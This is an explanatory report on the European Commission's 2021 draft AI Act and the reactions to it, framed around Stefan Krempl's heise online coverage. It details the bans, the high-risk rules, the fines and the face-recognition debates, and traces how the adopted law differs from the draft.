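# Stefan Krempl's heise online reporting on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act

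## What did Stefan Krempl report on, and when?

The German journalist Stefan Krempl covered the European Commission's draft of the AI Act and the first reactions to it for the technology news site heise online. The AI Act (KI-Verordnung in German) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The law regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses outright and allows "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or policing, to be sold only if they meet set requirements. It also requires that people be informed when chatbots and some other systems are used, and it places no new obligations on nearly all other systems.

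Krempl is a freelance author with a degree in communications who writes mainly about the politics and law of the internet and information technology, according to the entry *Krempl, Stefan 1969-* in KrimDok, a criminology catalogue at the University of Tübingen. The catalogue also lists two works on war and the internet, one about Kosovo.

heise online shares its expertise with the computer magazines c't and iX, with Technology Review and with the network magazine Telepolis, and calls itself one of the leading providers of high-tech news in German. Its editors work seven days a week and cover the politics around the industry as well as the industry itself, which is how an EU bill comes to be a story for a computer news site. The advertising page puts visits at 31.6 million, without giving the period, and counts 388,000 "decision makers" in its audience. Those are a publisher's figures for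 advertisers, on a page with data from 2026, so they are a rough guide at best to who was reading in April 2021.

About a dozen searches found no 2021 heise online article on the draft under Krempl's byline, so this section lists no dates, headlines or main points. The account of that spring relies instead on other outlets' news stories, notes by law firms and a privacy group, and the EU's own papers. These sources are good enough for the events and for much of the two texts, but they cannot replace Krempl's articles or show what Krempl chose to stress.

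### How an EU law is made

The Commission alone drafted the April 2021 text, which was only a proposal. Commission proposals go to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Both can amend a proposal, and it becomes law only when they agree on the same wording. They negotiate mostly in informal three-way talks with the Commission, known as trilogues. If these succeed early, Parliament adopts the agreed text at its first reading and the Council accepts it unchanged, so no further readings are needed.

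The AI Act went through that process slowly. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen* ("Containing artificial intelligence through human rights"), by the civil-rights association Humanistische Union, Parliament proposed extensive changes in the summer of 2023, partly to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, and its negotiators reached a compromise with the Council in early December. As a regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state, unlike a directive, which each country must first turn into national law. The compromise set a general transition period of two years.

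Amendments to a finished law go through the same procedure. In 2026 the three institutions held informal talks on a bill to simplify how the AI Act takes effect, and Parliament dealt with it at first reading in its June session, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026). According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the result moved the start of the strictest duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety check. The draft that heise readers saw in April 2021 was therefore more than six years away from full effect. *Brussels Orders Algorithms* has no named author, and heise translated it from German with technical help before its editors reviewed it, so it makes sense to search for the 2021 articles by German headline first.

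### Spring 2021

Before the draft law, the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, a discussion paper on what it might later propose. The White Paper aimed to spread the use of AI in Europe and to deal with the risks of particular uses, and the draft law was meant to serve the second aim, as eucrim's *Spotlight Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. The White Paper already contained much of what the Commission would later demand of high-risk systems. The law firm Heuking (2021) lists requirements for training data, transparency, robustness and accuracy, documentation, and human supervision.

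When more than 50 civil-society organisations wrote to the Commission on 1 April 2021, they knew roughly what it was planning. In their open letter, they called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, meaning the use of faces or other bodily features to identify large numbers of people, as eucrim reported in *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*.

Two weeks later, the draft leaked. Politico obtained an 81-page version, according to TechSpot's *EU planning to ban AI used in mass surveillance*, and Bloomberg also had a draft. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran Bloomberg's story on 14 April as *EU set to ban surveillance, start fines under new AI rules* (2021), which warned that details could still change before the Commission presented the measure. The next day, Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t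 comply* (2021) reported that Brussels was poised to ban AI that tracks people and ranks their behaviour.

The leak gave critics a week to respond before the Commission officially presented the draft. Within days, a cross-party group of 40 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to toughen the text, as MLex reported in *EU plan for AI regulatory framework unveiled to chorus of concerns* (2021). They wanted an explicit ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces and objected to an exemption for surveillance.

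On 21 April the Commission published its official proposal. According to the German broadcaster DW, Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, said that "there is no room for mass surveillance in our society", and officials hoped that the rules would set a standard for the rest of the world. The Council's secretariat received the text the following day and sent it to the national delegations on 23 April. The proposal is numbered COM(2021) 206, and its German title is *Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) ("Law on Artificial Intelligence").

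### From the leaked draft to the proposal

Heuking called the leaked version of the Commission's draft "only slightly different" from the published one. Another lawyers' note, The Legal 500's *The first-ever legal framework on AI*, is more careful and describes deviations in some areas. "Slightly" may be fair for the rules on whether a company's recruitment software would need a check before sale, but it understates the changes to the bans, which most of the headlines were about.

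In the leaked draft, the Commission wanted to ban AI that "manipulates human behaviour, opinions or decisions" to a person's detriment, as quoted by the American privacy organisation EPIC in *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021). This wording was so broad that it could plausibly have covered a shopping site whose AI steers customers into a bad purchase, even with every button in plain view. The proposal banned only manipulation through "subliminal techniques", according to *Machines Learning the Rule of Law*, an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog. The manipulation had to work below the level of awareness and result in physical or psychological harm. The shopping site fell outside this ban because its customers can see what is in front of them and lose only money.

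The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also became narrower. The leaked wording covered the use of information or predictions about "a person or group of persons" to target their vulnerabilities. The proposal protected only specific groups, defined by age or disability. Suppose a system infers that someone has gambling debts and shows them casino advertisements. The leaked wording fits that case well because the system uses a prediction about one person's vulnerability, but the proposal did not count debt as a vulnerability.

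Surveillance changed most. TechSpot quotes the leaked draft as prohibiting "indiscriminate surveillance of natural persons" when someone applies it to everybody without differentiation. That sentence names no technology. Following a whole population through the location of their phones would have counted as much as following them by their faces. Remote biometric identification, for its part, was not on the leaked list of bans: EPIC reported that users would need prior authorisation for it. (Science|Business wrote that prior authorisation would apply to high-risk uses in general. EPIC's narrower account is probably the right one, because for most high-risk systems the Commission relied on conformity assessment, a check before sale that the maker can often carry out alone.)

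The proposal Vestager presented a week later replaced the general ban on mass surveillance with a ban on "real-time" remote biometric identification by the police in public spaces, with exceptions. This was stricter than the leaked draft on live face recognition by the police, which had needed only a permit, but the proposal no longer prohibited other kinds of mass surveillance. *The Coming Crackdown*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the police could still use face recognition on recorded video. Vestager's remark about mass surveillance fit the leaked text better than the proposal she was presenting.

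The leaked draft exempted public authorities from its general surveillance ban when they acted to safeguard public security. The 40 members of Parliament attacked this exemption. Public security is the usual reason for watching a population, so exempting it leaves little of the ban in place. The proposal dropped both the general ban and this exemption. It had a closed list of exceptions to its ban on live biometric identification.

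The members' letter may not have prompted these changes, even though the Commission dropped the clause they disliked and added biometric identification to the list of bans. The Commission had less than a week after the letter, which is very little time to redraft a law, and the leaked text may already have been out of date when Politico obtained it. The ban was also much narrower than the one the members had asked for.

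Between the leak and the launch, the Commission cut back the bans but raised the maximum fines. The leaked draft set the maximum at €20 million or 4% of a company's annual turnover, the same as in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The proposal raised it to €30 million or 6% for the most serious violations, including breaches of the bans. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum rose from €400 million to €600 million.

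The Commission kept much else from the leaked draft, including the exclusion of military AI and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI. It also kept a ban on social scoring, the rating of people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or personal traits. DW described the proposed ban as one on scoring by governments, a limit that reports on the leak had not mentioned. EPIC, which had described the leaked draft with little criticism, was more critical of the official text. In *European Commission Proposes Risk-Based AI Regulation, Banning ‘Unacceptable’ Uses* (2021), published on 22 April, it called the prohibitions "very limited".

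Commentators confused the leaked draft with the official proposal almost immediately. Heuking's note appeared the day after the proposal but gives the leaked figure of 4% as the maximum fine for a banned use. *A new proposal for regulating AI in the EU*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links to the official publication but lists four bans in the leaked wording, including one on indiscriminate surveillance. Any German article from those weeks, including Krempl's, therefore needs to be checked for which text it describes. An article dated between 14 and 20 April can only describe the leaked draft. For later articles, the quickest check is the maximum fine they give for a banned use.

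## What would the draft have banned, and what would it have restricted?

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) would have banned four uses of AI. The rest of the proposal mostly set conditions. The lowest of its four risk tiers, which included spam filters and video games, would have carried no new duties.

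The high-risk rules are in Articles 6 to 51, according to Engelhard and Schiemann's *EU-Kommissionsvorschlag einer Verordnung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022). The proposal has 85 articles and nine annexes, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), so more than half of its articles deal with high-risk systems, which the Commission wanted to allow.

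A system's risk tier depended much more on its purpose than on its technology. For example, the police might need a judge's permission to run face-matching software on live video, but not to run it on week-old recordings.

### The four bans

The draft would have banned a system as manipulative only if it used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" in order to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm to that person or somebody else.

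The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities had the same condition about harm. It covered systems that take advantage of a group's age or its members' physical or mental disability to distort a member's behavior, even if the technique was not subliminal.

Krempl's report on the proposal has not turned up, but other coverage from the time shows how easy it is to misstate such conditions. GRC World Forums, a business news site, wrote that the manipulation ban applied only when harm "is caused", which is slightly too narrow because likely harm was enough. Vestager's own example is more confusing. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021), she explained the ban on subliminal techniques with a toy whose voice assistant manipulates a child into doing something dangerous. But the child hears everything the toy says, so the manipulation isn't subliminal.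 The toy is dangerous because small children tend to do as they are told, which puts it under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

Article 5 does not limit either of these bans to particular actors, so a ministry that used subliminal techniques on citizens would also have broken the law. *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes both bans as targeting private bodies, and most cases would probably have involved companies.

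The draft's ban on social scoring covered only public authorities and those working on their behalf. It concerned ratings of people's trustworthiness over a certain period of time, based on social behaviour or on known or predicted personal traits. Such scoring was banned if it led to bad treatment that was unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, or that occurred in a context unrelated to the one where the data originated.

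The draft would have banned a city from scoring parents on how often they return library books late and using that score to move their family down a nursery waiting list, because the score would affect an unrelated part of life. The ban would not have covered a private landlord who turned the same family away because of a commercial score. According to the Law Society of Ireland, Vestager announced a ban on "any type of scoring system" that ranks people by social behaviour, but the draft's ban was much narrower. DW correctly described it as a ban on government scoring.

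The ban on real-time remote biometric identification applied only to law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. *Facial Recognition-Related Provisions in the Draft AI Regulation* (2021), a collection of the relevant passages for a workshop five days after the launch, sets out the three purposes for which the police could still use it:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
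- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting a suspect or perpetrator of one of 32 listed crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

Even then, the police needed permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority, and they had to get it beforehand unless the matter was too urgent. The police could use the exceptions only if their country had passed a law allowing them, and a country could allow only some of them, or none.

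The Commission's draft would have banned both selling and using systems for manipulation, exploitation and social scoring, but it would have banned only the use of live biometric identification. A European company could therefore have kept selling the equipment to police forces entitled to an exception or to buyers outside the EU.

### The two routes into the high-risk tier

An AI system could be high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulated, or was itself such a product. The Europäische Kommission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the German text of the proposal, gives machinery, medical devices and toys as examples. The product also had to need an outside check before sale. For example, software that stops a press when a worker's hand comes too close is high-risk if the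 press needs such a check. The proposal did not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own, older approval systems. The EU would instead have to take the AI requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules for those sectors.

The other route was Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

1. Biometrics: remote identification of people, live or from recordings.
2. Critical infrastructure: safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
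3. Education and training: deciding who gets a place, and assessing students.
4. Employment: hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring staff.
5. Essential services: eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, and the dispatch of emergency services.
6. Law enforcement: for example, estimating the risk that someone will reoffend, or judging how reliable a piece of evidence is.
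7. Migration, asylum and border control: for example, assessing the risk a traveller poses, or helping to examine asylum applications.
8. Justice and democratic processes: helping judges to research facts and law and to apply the law to a case.

A system used in one of these areas was not automatically high-risk. School timetabling software, for example, would not have faced the high-risk requirements, because Annex III listed admissions and assessment but not timetabling. The Commission would have been able to add uses within the eight areas, but it would have needed the approval of Parliament and the Council to add a ninth area.

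### What makers of high-risk systems had to do

Under the proposal, a company selling software that ranks job applications, for example, would have needed a process for finding and reducing risks for as long as the product was in use. Its training data would have had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The company would also have had to write technical documentation that an authority could check, build the software to log its operation automatically, and give employers who bought it instructions explaining what it could and could not do. A person would have had to be able to oversee the software and overrule its results. The software would also have had to be accurate enough for its purpose and robust against faults and attacks.

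Under the draft, the employer had fewer duties than the maker. It had to follow the instructions, watch how the software performed and keep the logs. If it suspected that the software put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it had to tell the maker and stop using the software.

The conformity assessment came before the sale, and for seven of the eight areas in Annex III the maker carried it out alone. The company in the example would have gone through its own paperwork, concluded that its software met the requirements, and signed a declaration saying so. The Commission justified this in the proposal's explanatory memorandum on the grounds that the EU was only beginning to regulate AI, the sector was very innovative, and expertise in auditing was "only now being accumulated". It wanted to combine the makers' own checks with strong enforcement afterwards. This was a fair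 description of auditing in 2021, but the plan left a great deal to authorities, most of which did not yet have the expertise either.

Remote biometric identification was the exception, though the memorandum and the articles do not quite match. In the memorandum, the Commission wrote that a third party would assess such systems. *Facial Recognition-Related Provisions in the Draft AI Regulation* shows in a flowchart that, under Article 43, a maker that fully applied the official technical standards could choose to assess itself instead. An outside body was required only if the standards did not exist or the maker had not fully applied them. No such standards existed in April 2021, so outside checks would have been the rule at first and could have become rarer with time.

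For AI in regulated products, the assessment would have been part of the check the product already needed, so a maker of medical devices would not have had to go through two separate procedures.

After a successful assessment, the maker could attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, but had to keep monitoring the system. It also had to enter stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database, which EPIC noted would be open to the public. A system needed a new assessment after a substantial change, meaning one that changed its purpose or affected whether it met the requirements. Euronews (2021) gave "an update" as an example, but not every update met that definition.

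### Duties to inform people, and fines

The draft would have required that people be told when they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious, and when a system was reading their emotions or using their bodily features to sort them into categories such as age or sex. Anyone who published a deepfake, meaning realistic images, sound or video that AI had generated or altered, would have had to label it. There were exceptions for the police and, for deepfakes, for art and free expression.

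A system could be subject to both these duties and the high-risk rules. Emotion recognition was high-risk when the police or border authorities used it. For most other uses, only the duty to inform applied, which cep, a think tank in Freiburg, considered too little in its analysis *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz*.

The proposal had three levels of fines, each capped at a fixed sum or, for companies, at a share of their worldwide annual turnover if that was higher.

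| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Breaking a ban, or the rules on data for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% |
| Breaking any other requirement or duty | €20 million or 4% |
| Giving authorities or assessment bodies false or incomplete information | €10 million or 2% |

Among the high-risk requirements, only the data rules carried the top fine, although Euronews reported it for those requirements in general. A company that kept no logs, for example, faced the 4% limit. At every level, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum only when turnover is above €500 million. The limit for a banned use was therefore €30 million even for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, though authorities had to consider the company's size when they set the fine.

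The draft would have let each member state decide whether, and how much, to fine its own public bodies. The bans on social scoring and live biometric identification applied to what the state does, so the large fines in the headlines might never have applied to the organisations most likely to break those bans.

### Face recognition at a railway station

The German government wanted to introduce automatic face recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, according to Tagesspiegel's *EU-Kommission erwägt Regulierung von Gesichtserkennung*, a newspaper report on the Commission's ideas before the White Paper. At that stage the Commission was considering a temporary ban on face recognition in public spaces.

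Under the 2021 proposal, a station normally counted as a publicly accessible space, even if people needed a ticket to reach the platform. The Commission included most transport infrastructure in this category.

If a nine-year-old disappeared, the police might want to connect a station's cameras to a face recognition system that compares every passer-by with the child's photograph within seconds. The draft would generally ban such live use for law enforcement, but it makes an exception for searches for missing children. The police would still need a German law allowing such searches and permission from a court or independent authority, with limits on the time and place of the search. If the child had vanished ten minutes ago, they could start at once and apply for permission as soon as possible.

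Now suppose the police are looking for a pickpocket. Theft carries up to five years in prison in Germany, well over the three-year threshold, but ordinary theft is not among the 32 listed crimes. Fraud is on the list and also carries up to five years, so the police could have asked to scan a whole station for someone who cheats people in online auctions. The threshold depends on the maximum sentence the law allows, not the one the suspect is likely to get. A judge should still have refused the request, because each use also had to be strictly necessary and proportionate.

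The next day the police decide to search the station's recordings instead. The ban no longer applies, and the proposal no longer requires them to get permission. The software is still high-risk, so its maker must have met the requirements and completed the conformity assessment. One requirement, specific to remote biometric identification, was that at least two people confirm a match before anyone acted on it. EU privacy law for the police also continued to apply. The Commission did not want anyone to get around the ban with "minor delays", and defined later use as identification after "a significant delay". It did not say how many minutes or hours that meant. Searching yesterday's video is clearly later use, but a court might have had to decide whether a search running 15 minutes behind the cameras was too.

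A chemist's shop in the station concourse might want to compare customers' faces, live, with pictures of people it has caught stealing. The shop is also a publicly accessible space, but the ban would not apply because the shop is not a law enforcement authority. It would need no permission under the proposal either. The software would be high-risk, as it is for the police, and the same rule about two people confirming a match would apply. The General Data Protection Regulation would most likely have stopped the shop, because it generally forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, which shoplifters are unlikely to give. If the shop only wanted a camera that estimated customers' age or mood without identifying anyone, the proposal would have required little more than a sign at the door.

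Live identification was used around Frankfurt's main station in the summer of 2025, according to *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, a Left party motion in the German parliament by Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues. The adopted law's version of the ban was already in force by then.

### The high-risk rules in late 2026

The high-risk rules have taken longer. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act in *Verordnung zur Änderung der Verordnungen (EU) 2024/1689 und (EU) 2018/1139* (Europäische Kommission, 2025), and the amendment that followed moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, for the newspaper taz, that other parts of the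 law went ahead in early August 2026.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and asked for comments. They are meant for companies and the national authorities that will enforce the rules, chiefly the Federal Network Agency in Germany. heise online highlighted smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate, which the draft guidelines class as high-risk. Under the 2021 proposal, the same watch would have been subject to at most a duty to inform, so the adopted law is considerably stricter on emotion recognition.

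The 2021 draft classed every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The adopted law exempts some of them, for instance when they do only a narrow preparatory task. According to heise online, the Commission's draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of these exceptions, and a maker cannot avoid the high-risk tier by adding a requirement for human intervention. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, would stay high-risk even if a recruiter had to click "confirm" on every rejection.

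The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year, including 2026, whether Annex III needs changing, so the list could change again before its requirements take effect. The high-risk rules will not apply to the chemist's shop at the station until December 2027. Until then, its main obstacle is still the privacy law that predates the AI Act.

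## Who welcomed the draft, who objected, and who got their way?

Nearly everyone who commented on the draft in 2021, including its sharpest critics, welcomed the idea of an EU law on AI. They disagreed mainly about face recognition in public places. The critics won over the European Parliament on this in 2023, but lost much of what they had gained when Parliament negotiated with the member states.

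Krempl's reports on the reactions are also missing. The international press presented the Commission's position first. Insurance Journal's *EU Announces Tough Draft Rules on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) opens with the Commission's hope of setting global standards and turns in the second paragraph to civil rights groups, who feared that repressive governments would exploit loopholes. The opening also describes the draft as banning "most surveillance", which greatly overstates a ban on live biometric identification by the police with three exceptions. MLex, which covers regulation for specialists, put the "chorus of concerns" in its headline.

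### Campaigners and their allies in Parliament

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, was asking for bans before the draft existed. More than 60 human rights organisations and 116 members of the European Parliament joined it, according to *The EU AI Regulation*, the European AI Fund's round-up of comments from groups it supports. The 116 members wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 8 March 2021. Eucrim reported that they wanted the law to respect fundamental rights and raised the possibility of banning uses of AI that do not.

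The open letter of 1 April was firmer. Its signatories wanted a ban on biometric mass surveillance and wanted marginalised and affected communities to help write EU laws on AI. Two weeks later, only 40 of Parliament's 705 members signed the letter against the leaked draft, though its organisers had just days to collect names.

The campaigners mainly argued that if cameras can recognise people at a distance, nobody is anonymous in public any more, and some people will stay away from protests. More than 50 organisations made this argument in a 2022 open letter to members of Parliament. The letter appears on the site of ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression group, and in AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*.

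The Greens and their allies in Parliament also worried about mistakes. In Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021), a press release from launch day, the group welcomed clear rules but warned of "the false incrimination of countless individuals". If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 of them with a wanted person, the police get 100 false alarms. To guard against such errors, the draft required two people to confirm each match before anyone acted on it. Greens/EFA dismissed the draft's procedural requirements as "a mere smokescreen". The anonymity argument is stronger, because better software would reduce the false alarms but make it even harder to stay anonymous.

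The group also cited a YouGov survey of ten EU countries from March 2021, in which 55% of the respondents who took a position opposed biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. The press release described the opponents as "the majority of our people", but they may not have been a majority of everyone surveyed. If 15% had no opinion, for example, opponents made up about 47% of all respondents.

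In her answer to the 40 members, von der Leyen justified face recognition by the need to look for missing children and criminal suspects, according to *AI proposal*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens. Breyer was not convinced. In her letter, which the German Green member Rasmus Andresen published, von der Leyen also pointed out that the draft had safeguards for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, namely the duty to inform people and the high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III.

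The search for a missing child is the best argument against a total ban. Few people would want the police to ignore a station's cameras while someone is taking a nine-year-old onto a train. But this argument supports only one of the draft's three exceptions, and it doesn't justify searching for a fraudster. Even that one exception works only if the station already has the software, and a later law can then add more purposes.

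Some criticism went beyond surveillance. The European AI Fund quoted the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who summed up the draft as "big loopholes, private rulemaking, powerful deregulatory effects". By private rulemaking they meant that standards bodies, where companies have strong influence, would write the technical detail. The draft could have a deregulatory effect because member states often lose the right to pass stricter rules for a product when the EU harmonises them, so a light EU rule can leave people with less protection than no EU rule.

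### The data protection authorities

On 18 June 2021 the authorities that enforce EU privacy law gave their view in EDPB and EDPS's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme 5/2021* (2021) ("Joint Opinion 5/2021"). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They welcomed the Commission's decision to regulate AI. According to their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2021) wanted the EU to ban:

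- AI that automatically recognises human features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context, whether from faces, voices or the way people walk;
- biometric systems that sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds on which EU law prohibits discrimination;
- AI that infers emotions, except in special cases such as some health uses;
- every type of social scoring.

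"In any context" covered shops as well as the police, and recordings as well as live video. The authorities did not think the timing made much difference. A demonstrator whom the police identify from video a week after a protest is no more anonymous than one identified on the spot, and may be just as reluctant to go to the next protest. They also objected that a system used to find a few people has to process the faces of everybody who walks past. On social scoring, they pointed out that private companies such as social media and cloud providers also hold enough data to rate people.

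The obvious objection is that such a ban is too broad. Read literally, it would have stopped a search for a missing child even with a judge's approval. It might also have banned airport gates that compare travellers' faces with their passports, even for travellers who prefer them to queuing. EU privacy law already forbids many of the private uses the authorities had in mind, as with the chemist's shop, so a new ban would have affected the police most.

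The privacy authorities also recommended themselves as the national supervisors of the new law. They had a reasonable case, because they already investigate how software uses personal data. But they know little about whether a press will stop before it crushes a worker's hand, and they are not neutral about how much power they should have.

Dieter Kugelmann, the data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, had responded seven weeks earlier, on 29 April. In the LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz press release *EU-Vorschlag zu Künstlicher Intelligenz muss aus Datenschutz-Perspektive durchleuchtet werden* (2021), he welcomed the draft but wanted the EU to close the loopholes for face recognition, a milder demand than the joint opinion's. The press release also stressed that the law would directly affect the state, whose police and other public bodies he supervises.

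### Industry

The internet industry association eco welcomed the draft in *EU AI Package Paves the Way for Innovation* (2021), praising the Commission for avoiding "blanket overregulation" and concentrating on high-risk uses. It counted AI in vehicles among these uses, although the proposal did not apply directly to cars. It also cited a study it had helped to produce, which put AI's potential for Germany at around €488 billion by 2025. That figure was for AI in general, so it does not measure what the draft's rules would add or cost.

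Other associations' views on the draft are less clear. KI Bundesverband (2021), which represents German AI companies, published a nine-point plan in March 2021, before the draft leaked, so the plan was not a reaction to it. The association wanted Europe to lead in AI research, chips, cloud services and data, and accepted that some new uses raise ethical questions and call for quality standards. The digital business association BVDW did respond to the proposal, which it traced back to the EU's AI strategy of 2018. No statement from Bitkom, another large digital association, has turned up. It is therefore still unclear what these associations thought in spring 2021 about the definition of AI and the cost of the rules, though companies had reason to care about both.

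The draft's definition of AI, which cep sets out, was broad. It covered software that uses any technique on a list and produces results such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The list included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods. A large bank that rated borrowers with a formula from a statistics textbook would have been using AI, and its system would have counted as high-risk because Annex III included creditworthiness.

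A rejected borrower might reply that the method makes no difference to them. The broad definition also mattered less than it seems, because most software it covered would have been in the lowest tier, as the European Commission was still pointing out in December 2023. But it would still have mattered to a company whose only product was in the high-risk tier.

In the memorandum to its proposal, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the maker of an average high-risk system, worth €170,000, about €6,000 to €7,000. Checking that the system met them would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. If a small company had the same costs for a €40,000 product, they would come to between 23% and 36% of its value. Buyers would also pay an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the staff time that human oversight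 takes.

### The German government

Searches found no 2021 statements from the economics, justice, interior or labour ministries. On 17 September 2021, nine days before the federal election, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, welcomed the proposal as the world's first legal framework for AI (Bundesrat, 2021). Its opinion does not represent the views of the federal ministries.

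The next government, of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, took office that December. The three parties had promised in their coalition agreement to have EU law rule out biometric recognition in public spaces, which was close to what the campaigners wanted. On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament passed the AI Act, AlgorithmWatch reminded them of this promise in its *Offener Brief* (2024), an open letter to the German parliament, the Bundestag.

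Germany's promise had not become the Council's position. Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban live biometric identification in public spaces, without exceptions. In *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* ("The member states' wish list"), Henning published a document from the final negotiations on the news site netzpolitik.org. It shows that the governments, however, wanted to keep emotion recognition, the automatic sorting of people by ethnicity, and biometric analysis of recorded video. Because this was the governments' joint list, it does not show how hard Germany had pushed for its own promise. Germany, France and Italy publicly pushed to let the makers of large general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

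### Which demands became law

The bans have applied since February 2025, and there are now more of them than in the draft.

The data protection authorities got most of what they wanted on social scoring. The AI Act's ban on it is no longer limited to public authorities, so it can also apply to a private landlord who uses AI to turn a family away because of overdue library books. But the ban still has conditions and does not cover "every type" of scoring. A score that leads to fair treatment in the context the data came from is still legal.

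The authorities got less of what they wanted on emotion recognition. The Act bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use AI to detect irritation in its employees' voices, but it may do so with its customers' voices if it follows the high-risk rules and tells them. Police and border agencies may also keep using emotion recognition under those rules. The Act bans systems that use people's bodily features to deduce such things as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for the police. Gender, which the authorities had also named, is not on that list, so the ban does not cover an advertising screen that guesses whether a passer-by is a man or a woman.

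The bans on manipulation and exploitation moved back towards the leaked draft. Manipulation no longer has to be subliminal, because the ban now also covers deliberately deceptive techniques, and "significant" financial harm can be enough. A shopping site whose AI tricks customers out of their savings could now break the law. The Act also protects people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable, such as gamblers with debts, but again only if the harm is significant.

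Campaigners did not get the full ban they wanted on live face recognition by the police. The three exceptions in the Commission's draft survived, but in a tighter form. The list of crimes for which the police may use it to look for a suspect fell from 32 to 16 and no longer includes fraud. The crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a system.

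Face recognition on recordings stayed legal as well. The Act adds a requirement that the draft lacked. Police searching recordings for a particular suspect need approval from a court or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They do not need approval to establish who a suspect is initially. Patrick Breyer complained in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that the negotiators had announced a limit to serious crimes and then dropped it. He is right about recordings, because the Act allows such searches for any criminal offence, including pickpocketing, but the list of 16 crimes still applies to live recognition. The approval requirement does not start until December 2027 because it is one of the high-risk rules.

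Member states may pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification. A Bundestag paper records a call for Germany to ban it completely, and cites a heise article reporting that several members of the three coalition parties supported tighter national limits. During a later reform of the Federal Data Protection Act, heise's *Data protection amendment* reported that both police representatives and activists backed a ban on face recognition. One activist, from the civil rights group GFF, argued that the software often misidentifies people who are not white, which also makes police work more difficult.

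Germany has since moved the other way. AlgorithmWatch (2026) lists bills that would let the police compare faces and other biometric data with material from the open internet to find suspects and even witnesses. The asylum office could do the same with people who have no valid passport. The bills may conflict with another ban added after the 2021 draft, on AI that builds face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. The Bundestag's research service calls internet matching technically and legally contested, and cites a September 2025 expert report for AlgorithmWatch. The expert concluded that such searches are not practicable without a database. If the expert is right, the police would need the kind of database that the Act forbids building with AI, unless the government finds a more targeted way to gather the pictures.

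Companies gained in other parts of the law. The Act drops the draft's list of techniques and defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce its results. This excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the bank's textbook formula may no longer count as AI. Small companies also face much lower maximum fines, because the lower of the two limits now applies to them. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum for a banned use fell from €30 million to €140,000. Together with the exemptions from Annex III and the delay to the high-risk rules, these changes are a good result for industry, although makers of general-purpose models have duties that the 2021 draft did not contain.

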